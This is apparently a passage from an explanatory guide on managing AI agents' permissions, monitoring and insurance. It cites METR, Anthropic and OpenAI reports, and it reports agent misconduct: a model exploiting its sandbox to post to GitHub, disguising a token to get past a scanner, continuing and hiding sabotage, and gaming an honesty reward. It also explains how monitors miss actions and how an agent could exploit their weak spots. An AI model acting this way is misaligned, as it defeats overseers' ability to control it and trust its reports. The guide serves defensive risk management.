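People are more likely to say no when they are asked less often and about larger decisions. They rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must have been about taste or technique rather than danger, but they suggest that people had read the plans. An engineer who approves three changes to live systems a day is in a much better position to judge each one than an engineer who has just clicked through 50 prompts. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its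 paid plans from August, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

### Gating for intent inside AI companies

The problem of intent is hardest for AI developers, because they give their newest and least familiar models access to their own research and computers. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR assessed whether the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how it used and monitored them.

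METR asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small one, but lacked the means to make it hard to shut down. In *Landmark new METR report*, an episode for non-specialists from the advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) described the models as "comically bad" at key parts of the process.

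So in early 2026, the agents' incompetence protected these companies from any misaligned intent the agents may have had. Nobody designed that protection, and it weakens with each new model. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

The companies took part voluntarily. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public learning of it, and they could remove private information about themselves. METR kept control of the final text, but it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid enough nor important enough to defend. These terms are more likely to have led the text to understate the danger than to exaggerate it.

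Developers have also begun to rate the risk from their own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In April, it rated the risk for Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. The company raised its rating to "low" in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

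These ratings do not cover honest mistakes. Anthropic assesses the risk that a model will attempt a harmful action and succeed. It estimates the two parts separately, assessing the model's alignment for the first and monitoring and security for the second. A model that accidentally deleted someone's files every day could still be rated "very low", so a company deciding whether to let an agent tidy its drive should not treat the rating as a measure of reliability.

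In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a close reading of the August assessment, Mowshowitz explains that Anthropic breaks the risk down into how likely a given kind of misalignment is, how much harm it would cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Much of the argument depends on the claim that current models probably cannot undermine oversight without leaving signs. Anthropic's reasoning led to a rating of "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain.

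Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but doubts parts of the argument. Anthropic relies on noticing misbehaviour, yet it found its own security-test incidents only when the break-in at Hugging Face prompted a search. He also objects that the eight scenarios Anthropic examines, such as sabotaging safety research, mostly require a deliberate plan, although the agents in the Hugging Face case did much of their damage while pursuing another goal. Anthropic's definition of harmful misalignment covers unintended harm, but the scenarios matter more because a company builds its gates against the scenarios it has listed.

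It is unclear what the higher rating changed. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly. The company used a model called "Model 2" heavily for its own work and had no plans to release it, but it described keeping exploratory models in-house as part of its normal research process. The risk labels are also imprecise. The system card for Mythos 5, which Anthropic published in June, already described the alignment risk as remaining "low".

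### OpenAI's thresholds, stages and safety cases

OpenAI bases some of its safeguards on what a model can do. In August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was strengthening its safeguards because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached this level. A model at this level can, with suitable tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The designation requires stronger safeguards regardless of how rarely the model makes mistakes.

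Such gates take a lot of computing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing required. A company worried only about mistakes such as typing errors and misread folder names would struggle to justify that increase.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. The most detailed press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes what changes at each stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. When employees start using the model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk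 and from then on relies more on the model's alignment and on automatic checks. After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious use across many accounts.

A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. It makes sense for any company to do the same. Before giving delete rights to an agent with a good read-only record, the company should ask what the agent could do with those rights that it couldn't do before, and whether the company's safeguards cover that.

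In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents explaining why they believe it is safe to proceed before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for an aircraft.

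A safety case suits the problem of intent because it can combine evidence that no single failure rate captures, such as what the model can reach, what its training rewarded and how quickly somebody could stop it. Its weakness is that the developer writing the argument is eager to proceed. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

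### When a better agent needs a tighter gate

For most permissions, concerns about incompetence and misaligned intent lead to the same decision. Either concern is reason enough not to give an agent the only key to the backups, for example. The two conflict when a stronger model replaces a weaker one, because a company that fears mistakes can then relax its restrictions, while one that fears misaligned intent has a reason to tighten them.

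Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object to Anthropic's comparison of Mythos Preview to an expert mountain guide. They argue that clients choose a guide and a mountain, whereas people who depend on AI are more like passengers on a plane, with the AI as the engine and partly the aircraft itself. This is a fair point about consent, especially for customers who have no say in which agent handles their data. But the comparison's main claim still holds, because an engine that fails less often can also be used for longer flights with more people aboard.

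Mythos Preview's test results show the conflict in one model. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that the UK AI Security Institute found that the model did not start sabotage on its own in the tests. But when testers gave it a record in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of its predecessors and often disguised this. Anthropic had also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that control should depend less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and permissions that must be renewed.

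Giving an agent more information creates a similar conflict. An agent that can read the company's server plans is less likely to mistake a live database for an old one, but it can also more easily find the job records. Explaining why a gate blocked an action helps a confused agent do better next time, but it also lets an agent with its own aim learn something about how the gate works.

Auto mode offers a partial solution, because the information can go to the classifier that checks the agent's actions instead of to the agent. The classifier now receives a list of what would be lost before a command that could discard unsaved work, and information on whether a destination for data is public or private. The company could similarly have a separate program check every deletion against a list of live databases, so that the agent would make fewer damaging mistakes without being given any new information.

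### Putting numbers on a permission

The company eventually has to decide without knowing whether its agent has an unwanted aim. Suppose, using invented figures, that letting the agent delete files without approval saves $50,000 worth of time a year, and mistakes cost the expected $4,000. If the agent has an aim that the permission would serve, the expected loss over the year is $10 million, allowing for the chance that an attempt fails.

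Let *p* be the probability that the agent has such an aim. With probability 1 − *p*, the company gains $50,000 and loses $4,000. With probability *p*, it gains $50,000 and loses $10 million, which includes any mistakes. Granting the permission pays on average if

50,000 − (1 − *p*) × 4,000 − *p* × 10,000,000 > 0

which gives

*p* < (50,000 − 4,000) ÷ (10,000,000 − 4,000) ≈ 0.46 per cent.

The company should therefore grant the permission only if it puts the probability of misaligned intent below about one in 217. Now suppose it keeps a copy of its customer data beyond the agent's reach and limits how much the agent can delete in a day, so that the loss under intent cannot exceed $500,000. The threshold rises to 46,000 ÷ 496,000, or 9.3 per cent. Other changes have very different effects:

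| Situation | Value of autonomy | Loss from mistakes | Loss under intent | Grant if *p* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $50,000 | $4,000 | $10 million | 0.46% |
| The agent makes no mistakes at all | $50,000 | $0 | $10 million | 0.50% |
| The company caps the loss | $50,000 | $4,000 | $500,000 | 9.3% |
| The cap fails one time in 20 | $50,000 | $4,000 | $975,000 | 4.7% |
| The cap holds but costs $20,000 a year | $30,000 | $4,000 | $500,000 | 5.2% |
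| A stronger model errs less but could do more harm | $50,000 | $1,000 | $20 million | 0.25% |

Removing every mistake barely changes the threshold, while limiting the worst loss raises it twentyfold. The model in the last row makes a quarter as many mistakes, but allowing it to act requires nearly twice as much confidence in its intentions. The stronger model would probably also do more useful work, and if the value of autonomy doubled to $100,000, the threshold would return to about 0.5 per cent. Greater capability therefore justifies a stricter threshold only when the possible harm grows faster than the benefit.

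At $20,000 a year, the cap saves the company money on average only if the probability of intent is above about 0.21 per cent. Between 0.21 and 5.2 per cent, the company should grant the permission with the cap, and above 5.2 per cent it should keep approving deletions by hand.

Nobody can estimate the probability of misaligned intent to a fraction of a per cent. Anthropic says "low" without giving a number, passing tests cannot establish one if the agent may recognise that it is being tested, and the rates at which Lynch and colleagues saw models misbehave come from scenarios built to provoke it. This uncertainty is the best reason to limit the size of the possible loss. Suppose one engineer puts the probability at 0.1 per cent and another at 5 per cent. They disagree about granting the permission without a cap, but both can accept it with the $20,000 cap, although the first will think the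 money is wasted.

The rule gives every dollar equal weight, which is unsuitable for a small firm. If a $10 million loss would bankrupt the company, it should require a probability below 0.46 per cent. The company should also count customers' losses, since customers gain little from the $50,000 in saved time.

### The price of a wrong diagnosis

After an incident, the company has to decide whether to restore the permission. If it treats a mistake as intent and withdraws the permission for good, it forgoes $46,000 a year. If it treats intent as a mistake and restores the permission, it ends up $9.95 million worse off, or $450,000 with the cap. The second error costs about 216 times as much as the first, or about ten times as much with the cap.

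In the earlier example of an agent that ignored clear warnings, the probability of misaligned intent was 17 per cent, falling to about 7 per cent if the agent then accepted an offer to abandon the task. With a free and reliable cap, the threshold is 9.3 per cent, so the agent's acceptance would change the decision. Without a cap, the threshold is 0.46 per cent, and the company should keep the permission withdrawn whether or not the agent accepts. Investigating the agent's intent is therefore more useful when the company has already limited what could go wrong.

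Wrongly suspecting misaligned intent also causes harm that the $46,000 doesn't include. The folder is still called "orders_old", so the next employee or agent to tidy the drive may make the same mistake. If managers respond to every error with more permission prompts, people may approve them without reading or switch them off, as many Claude Code users did.

Mistaking recklessness for confusion is a subtler error. If the company only corrects the folder's name and restores the permission, it overlooks that an overeager agent may have known it was guessing. Such an agent needs a firm limit on what it may delete as well as a clearer name for the folder. If the company instead treats the same agent as a schemer, it might spend months looking for a hidden goal when a rule against unrequested deletions would have prevented most of the danger.

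It is cheaper for the company to suspend the permission first and investigate the cause afterwards. Suspending it for two weeks costs about $1,800 in lost benefit. If the probability of intent is 17 per cent and the harm is equally likely at any time of year, leaving the permission in place for those two weeks has an expected loss of about $65,000 without the cap and $3,300 with it.

OpenAI has done this on a much larger scale. According to 日本時事新聞, it announced in August that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access during training. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause, and added blocks in two independent layers.

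A pause helps only if someone can carry it out quickly. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs have no way to stop.

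## Designing monitoring for each kind of failure

A company can stop an agent only after somebody notices a problem. Monitoring means recording what agents do and having a person, a program or another AI model examine some of the record, before or after an action takes effect. The company needs to know how often mistakes happen and what causes them, but to deal with misaligned intent it has to catch individual actions, some of which the agent may have made to look ordinary.

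| Design choice | For mistakes | For misaligned intent |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | A random sample of all work | Every action that could do serious damage |
| The agent's own reports | Useful, though often too rosy | Little weight unless they incriminate the agent |
| Independence of the checker | It should not share the agent's misunderstandings | It must also be out of the agent's reach |
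| When to intervene | Before irreversible steps, otherwise afterwards | Before any consequential step |
| Response to one confirmed case | Repair the fault and look for others like it | Suspend the permission for every copy of the model |

### Random samples and consequential actions

Suppose the company's agents take 10,000 actions in a week and a reviewer has time to examine 500. If 2 per cent of the actions contain an error, a random sample of 500 will include about ten errors. The reviewer can then estimate that the true rate is between roughly 1 and 3.6 per cent, and can see which folders or instructions lead to errors.

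A single deliberate deletion among the 10,000 actions has only a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample. The reviewer would do better to check every deletion on the live servers, every change to permissions and every transfer of data outside the company. If there are 300 of these, the reviewer still has time to check 200 random actions. The company should keep the random checks because the list of dangerous actions is a guess and may miss some.

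A list of dangerous actions also misses harm that builds up over many steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. It was told to post its results only on the company's messaging system, but its benchmark asked for them on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked an access token, and the model disguised the token to get past the scanner and openly described doing so.

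OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole trace as it grows, because steps that look acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would approve. Part of the problem was incompetence, since the company's models remembered instructions less well in long sessions. Training them to remember instructions kept them within bounds for longer.

When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the misses low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine, but it timed out, so its low rating seems partly due to luck.

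### What Anthropic and OpenAI monitor internally

In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic described two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, that examined most employees' use of its models after the fact. One read only what the agent wrote, including its reasoning, and the other also read what the agent had received:

| Internal traffic | Agent's output only | Input and output |
|---|---|---|
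| Most common agent software | All output with extended reasoning | 25% of exchanges in which the agent acts |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 5% of output with extended reasoning | 0.2% |
| Everything | No general sample | 0.02% |

The second monitor also examined what the first one flagged. Each flagged about 1 per cent of ordinary traffic. An automatic filter then discarded most of the flags, and researchers read around 50 traces a week. This design is mainly meant to catch misaligned intent, and its coverage is heaviest where agents can do the most.

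Such a design can keep mistakes from reaching a reviewer. Claude Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitors flagged both cases, but neither reached a researcher through this system. Anthropic would have wanted to see both, and thinks they were likely missed because the second stage concentrated on routes to severe harm. A company that worries about both kinds of failure should give them separate queues, so that reviewers don't pass over accidental deletions in favor of suspected sabotage.

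This system did not cover training or most tests. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of traces afterwards, so the cybersecurity tests that went wrong were not fully monitored. By the end of August, it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

OpenAI runs a check that takes little computing on all the activity it monitors, and more intensive checks on a very small part of it. In the system that OpenAI described in August, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing. The system covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier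 model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers as activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

These are the companies' descriptions of their own systems. A business without access to a model's activations can still copy the staged arrangement by having a simple program check every command and a language model check the few the program flags.

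### One alarm in six

Suppose that ten of the week's 10,000 actions are dangerous. The company runs a checker with the rates Anthropic measured for auto mode's classifier, which missed 17 per cent of dangerous actions and flagged 0.4 per cent of harmless ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8.3 | 1.7 | 10 |
| Harmless | 40 | 9,950 | 9,990 |
| All actions | 48.3 | 9,951.7 | 10,000 |

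The checker catches about eight dangerous actions and misses two. It also flags 40 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in six is real (8.3 ÷ 48.3).

This is a decent result if the concern is mistakes. At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer needs eight hours a week to find most of the errors, and the two missed errors will probably be about as serious as the rest. If the concern is misaligned intent, the misses matter more and may be more numerous, because an agent with its own aim may act where it expects the checker to be weak.

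### The agent's own account

When an agent is merely confused, its own reports are an easy source of information. If it writes "deleted orders_old, which looked unused since 2024", an engineer who knows the folder is still needed can restore it the same day. The company can also ask the agent to list the steps it was least sure of. These reports tend to be too favourable, as with the unfinished work Redwood Research described, so somebody should compare a few of them with the log.

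Users' reactions can also reveal failures. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes having reasoning models read real conversations for signs that the user was not helped, including signs that users give without realising anything is wrong. This should work well for detecting misunderstood requests. It will miss harm to people outside the conversation, and users may be happy with an agent that has failed but is good at appearing successful.

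To guard against misaligned intent, the company needs a log that the agent does not write and cannot edit. Anthropic found that a model's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, so it makes sense to use one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that is given only the commands and their effects.

Anthropic also tried its current safeguards on the three main incidents from its security tests. The new monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour, and auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of the three incidents. These results are encouraging, but new incidents are harder to catch than known ones.

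### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second checker helps only if it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose each of two checkers misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions, and the reviewer looks at anything that either one flags. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same action 2.9 per cent of the time (0.17 × 0.17), and the expected number of misses among the ten dangerous actions falls from 1.7 to 0.3. The reviewer also gets about 80 false alarms instead of 40. A copy of the first checker with the same instructions may miss the same actions and catch almost nothing more.

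A checker that looks for mistakes benefits more from having different information than from being a different model, so even a simple list of live databases makes a good second check. To guard against misaligned intent, the company also has to ask whether the agent could alter, disable or influence the checker.

A model used as a monitor might also overlook misconduct by a copy of itself. Anthropic tested this by using Mythos Preview as a monitor in small simulated cases and saw no concerning behaviour, though the cases were probably not very realistic and another Claude model did most of the grading. Its researchers also spent tens of hours reading records from training and testing, including some picked at random so that the selection didn't depend on any model's score. This is slow, but it is one of the few checks that do not assume the monitor is honest.

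### Teams of agents that leave safety to each other

Companies often put several agents on one job and may count on them to notice each other's errors. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same work to a single agent and to a team of nine. In the basic team, a manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer. The programmers could not message each other. All nine agents in a team ran on the same model, and the researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times on each of five Claude models.

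In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the first goal. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, knowing that a missed case was fatal.

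The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' did. The gap between team and single agent was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, about 35 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. In a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the others. A company therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the team's record on a different task.

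Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. On the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Across the models, a single agent caught about 24 percentage points more cases than a team. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The evidence is weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Another weakness is that the AI model that labelled the behaviours knew how each run had ended, although it had to support each label with a quotation from the trace.

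Several obvious remedies did not reliably work. The researchers tried having a partner, the other programmers or the manager review each piece of work, with and without instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. They also told the programmers that each was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task, but not consistently.

The best remedy combined two changes. The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and made one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent. On the news task, teams came within a few points of that level for every model except Opus 4.6, which was still 8 points short. The two changes seem to work differently, since the lead restored testing and fixing, while the specification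 made the agents more cautious without making them test more. A similar arrangement with an ethics lead also improved business proposals written by teams running on Opus 4.1.

These failures don't require misaligned intent. The agents were cooperating, and many kept to their assigned part, which is usually what a company wants. The study covers only Claude models and tasks with deliberately incompatible goals, but its advice to have one agent test the finished result takes little effort to follow.

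A safety lead is much weaker protection against misaligned intent than against incompetence. It runs on the same model as the rest of the team and is allowed to change any file, so if the model has an unwanted aim, the lead is the agent best placed to pursue it. The company can let the lead fix files and stop the work without giving it control over the logs or the final release.

### When to interrupt

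The database deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something concerning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing an agent within an hour is quick if it works for days, but far too slow to prevent a deletion like the one at PocketOS.

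Irreversible actions need to be checked before they run. Anthropic built a classifier for its test environments that looks for attempts to break out and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task after an ordinary mistake would often waste good work.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works when the company can undo the damage. Anthropic argues that it also works against misaligned intent, because a model that attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitors another chance to catch it. This depends on how often the model attacks. If it makes one attack on average, spread at random over many opportunities, then in about 58 per cent of the cases where it attacks at all, it attacks only once. If it makes three on average, the figure is 16 per cent. Later review is therefore a reasonable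 defence against frequent, recoverable harm but a poor one against a single serious act.

The company also has to decide what happens while nobody is sure. OpenAI's monitor for long sessions pauses the agent and lets the user resume it after checking it, which suits mistakes and overeager behaviour because the user knows what they wanted. Its rule for serious alerts in research puts the burden on whoever wants to continue, which suits misaligned intent. *Control Room*, OpenAI's central system for stopping research models, follows the same principle. If it goes down, the models' output stops too, so an agent would gain nothing by disabling it.

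### What one detection should change

In the earlier example, the company expected two mistaken deletions a year, so finding one barely changes that forecast. The company should restore the data, rename the folder, look for other folders with misleading names and let the agent keep working.

If an investigation confirms the aim, the forecast of two purposeful deletions rises to 200, and the company should withdraw the permission from every copy of the model, including copies with clean records.

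Every copy of a model may also make the same mistake, such as misreading "orders_old", but correcting the name fixes that for all of them. Recklessness also comes from the model rather than the job, so firmer limits should apply to every copy. After a prompt injection, the company needs to find every agent that read the planted text, whichever model it runs on.

Anthropic says its staff respond to strange behaviour by reversing the damage, searching for similar actions, adding safeguards and changing the training where appropriate. They are less likely to investigate failures that are rare and have no clear path to a major incident. This is sensible for mistakes, but a rare failure may be the only visible sign of an unwanted aim. Anthropic has not measured how well these investigations catch misaligned models. OpenAI now includes investigations of misalignment incidents in its guidelines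 for safety cases.

Developers can also undo training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a version from before the model learned these habits and changed the training exercises.

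Penalising a model whenever the monitor raises an alarm is risky, because the model may stop misbehaving or may just learn to avoid the alarm. The risk is smaller for a simple error, such as a wrong date format, because there is little to hide, but if the misbehaviour is intentional, the developer could lose its best source of evidence. Anthropic therefore modified the classifier it uses during training to avoid rewarding evasion.

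### Privacy, delay and ignored alarms

Monitoring for mistakes can be done with fairly little intrusion on privacy, because a few hundred random jobs, with customers' names removed, are enough to estimate an error rate. Monitoring for intent requires complete traces, which may contain employees' messages, passwords and customer records. The company also has to keep these traces for a long time, since incidents can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic found its January incident only in August. Because the stored traces are worth stealing, the company should limit who can read them and delete routine ones sooner than those that record consequential actions.

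Monitoring also takes computing power and time. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say how much of its total computing the 20 per cent applies to, so the total computing used for monitoring is unknown. At the same rate, checking a random 5 per cent of the work would add about 1 per cent to the computing used. Checks that run before an action also make the agent wait, which is a good reason to reserve them for steps that nobody can undo.

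False alarms can also make reviewers less attentive, an effect that is easy to overlook. When one alarm in six is real, a reviewer who dismisses every alarm is right five times out of six. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training exercises as false alarms, which kept those exercises in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

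A company can measure this by planting known cases, such as 20 simulated dangerous deletions a month, and counting how many the checker flags and how many of those the reviewer takes seriously. Random audits are a poor substitute when dangerous actions are rare. If the checker has missed two among about 9,950 unflagged actions, an audit of 500 has a 10 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Planted cases help with both threats, but they test for mistakes better than for misconduct, because their writers can only imitate misconduct they have thought of.

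A log the agent cannot change, a check before irreversible steps, and a monitor given the agent's permissions also serve both purposes. Anthropic now asks outside testers to give their monitors the permitted scope of each exercise, and to write limits as instructions ("do not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("you have no internet access"). A confused agent is less likely to misread an instruction, so if an agent breaks one, confusion is a less likely explanation.

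## Estimating and insuring the losses

Gates and monitors will miss some failures, so the company also has to decide how much money to set aside for the losses and whether to insure part of them. Insurers are good at pricing accidents that are frequent and independent. Agents' mistakes sometimes fit this description, but harm they cause on purpose rarely does.

### How a policy divides a loss

An insurer starts with how often losses occur (frequency) and how much each one costs (severity). Suppose the company's agents still delete live data by mistake twice a year. Staff can usually restore the data for $2,000, but one time in 20 the backup fails and the loss is $100,000. The average severity is then $6,900, and the expected loss is $13,800 a year.

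A deductible is the part of each loss that the customer pays first, and a limit is the most that the insurer will pay. With a deductible of $10,000 and a limit of $50,000 for each deletion, the two sides would share the cost like this:

| Type of deletion | Expected number a year | Cost of each | Company pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup works | 1.9 | $2,000 | $2,000 | Nothing |
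| Backup fails | 0.1 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The insurer's expected claims are $5,000 a year. The premium, the price of the policy, has to be higher than this, partly to cover administration and partly because claims vary so much from year to year. The insurer pays nothing in about nine years out of ten and $50,000 in most of the others. Its tail loss, the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, is about $55,000, or 11 times the expected claims.

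Pooling many customers makes the total much more predictable. If the insurer has 1,000 such customers and their mistakes are independent, it expects 100 claims a year, costing $5 million. In the worst 5 per cent of years it pays about 121 claims, costing $6 million. Pooling cuts the tail loss per customer from $55,000 to about $6,000, so the insurer can charge only a little more than the expected claims and still be fairly sure of covering the actual ones.

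### Pricing a job from its trace

To set such a price, the insurer needs to know the frequency and severity of losses, but agents have no long history of claims. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating both from the agent's own traces, which it calls "trace-economic underwriting". Underwriting means deciding whether to insure something and on what terms.

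Their unit of insurance is a single monitored job, which combines a customer, a task and a trace. The model's name isn't enough to set a price, because the same command may be harmless in a test copy and ruinous in a payments system.

Fixed rules convert the trace into an expected loss, without a language model acting as judge. A program sorts the agent's actions into types, such as reading, writing and deleting, and gives each action a score:

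action score = irreversibility × weighted average of blast radius, uncertainty, timing and attribution

Uncertainty is how unsure the agent is likely to be about the action, and timing is where the action falls in the job. Attribution is how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused a loss. Because irreversibility multiplies everything else, it works as a gate. An action that changes nothing scores zero, however uncertain the agent is. Some of the default values are:

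| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Read or search | 0 |
| Change a file that has a version history | 0.10 |
| Delete something that staff can restore | 0.70 |
| Send a message outside the company | 0.80 |
| Complete a payment | 0.90 |
| Delete something permanently | 1.00 |

In one worked example, an agent repairs code that reads dates and then runs an update on a live database. Eight of its ten actions change nothing and score zero. The database update, which overwrites live records without a trial run, scores 0.62. The score for the whole trace is 0.29, a weighted average of the mean action score (60 per cent) and the worst action score (40 per cent). An S-shaped curve converts this into a 22 per cent chance of a loss. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453.

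For this job, the premium is

premium = 1.05 × expected loss + 0.3 × tail loss + $50 for administration

Xu and colleagues estimate the tail loss, the average of the worst 5 per cent of outcomes, at $18,327, which gives a premium of $12,324. Their tail estimate looks too low. If the job goes wrong 22 per cent of the time and costs $29,200 on average when it does, the tail loss must be at least $29,200. That would raise the premium to about $15,600.

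Neither premium is worth paying if an engineer can check the update first, at a cost of $80 under the same assumptions. Xu and colleagues recommend a review whenever it is expected to prevent more in claims than it costs. Under their rule, the agent in this example would stop for review just before the database update.

### Results that depend on assumed losses

Xu and colleagues tested their pricing on 25,000 invented jobs for four kinds of customer. When every customer paid the same premium, the price differed from the true expected loss by an average of $17,700 a job. Pricing from traces reduced the error to $569. Under the flat premium, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 a job, and financial customers underpaid by as much as $55,000. This would lead to adverse selection, in which low-risk customers leave, the remaining pool becomes riskier, and the insurer has to raise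 the premium again.

The warning about flat premiums is more convincing than the $569 figure. Xu and colleagues generated each invented trace from the job's true probability of failure plus a little random noise, so the trace was bound to reveal that probability. Real traces reveal much less. On 5,000 recorded runs by coding agents, their method rated a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A small test on customer-service tasks suggested that the relationship between estimated risk and failure can even reverse, because some agents fail when rules prevent them from acting.

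On 1,000 of the real coding traces, better pricing left the tail loss unchanged, since a premium only moves a loss from one party to another. Reviewing the 19 per cent of jobs that the trace marked as worth checking cut the tail loss by 72 per cent, to about $3,100. A simpler rule, under which jobs were reviewed whenever a dangerous type of tool appeared, required more reviews and left a tail loss of about $5,000.

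The agents in this test took real actions, but the losses were hypothetical. Xu and colleagues assigned dollar amounts by rule and assumed how much of a loss a review would prevent. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests that the rules are sensible but doesn't confirm the amounts. The researchers offer the results as evidence about which approach works better, not as rates an insurer could charge.

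They also simulated whether an insurer's premiums would cover its claims and costs for the period without outside capital. With the weight of 0.3 on tail loss, premiums were sufficient in only 24 per cent of simulations. Raising the weight to 1 increased this to 80 per cent, but fewer customers were willing to buy at the higher price.

### Why the agent needs a bounded role

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price an agent only in a defined role, with a fixed type of task, limited permissions and comparable past traces. One reason is that the number of past jobs an insurer needs data on grows in proportion to the number of features of a trace that might affect the loss. If a role allows at most 100 steps and the insurer records five features of each, it has at most 500 features to learn about. If an agent may do anything, the number of features has no limit, because its next job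 may involve tools and dangers that appear in none of the earlier traces.

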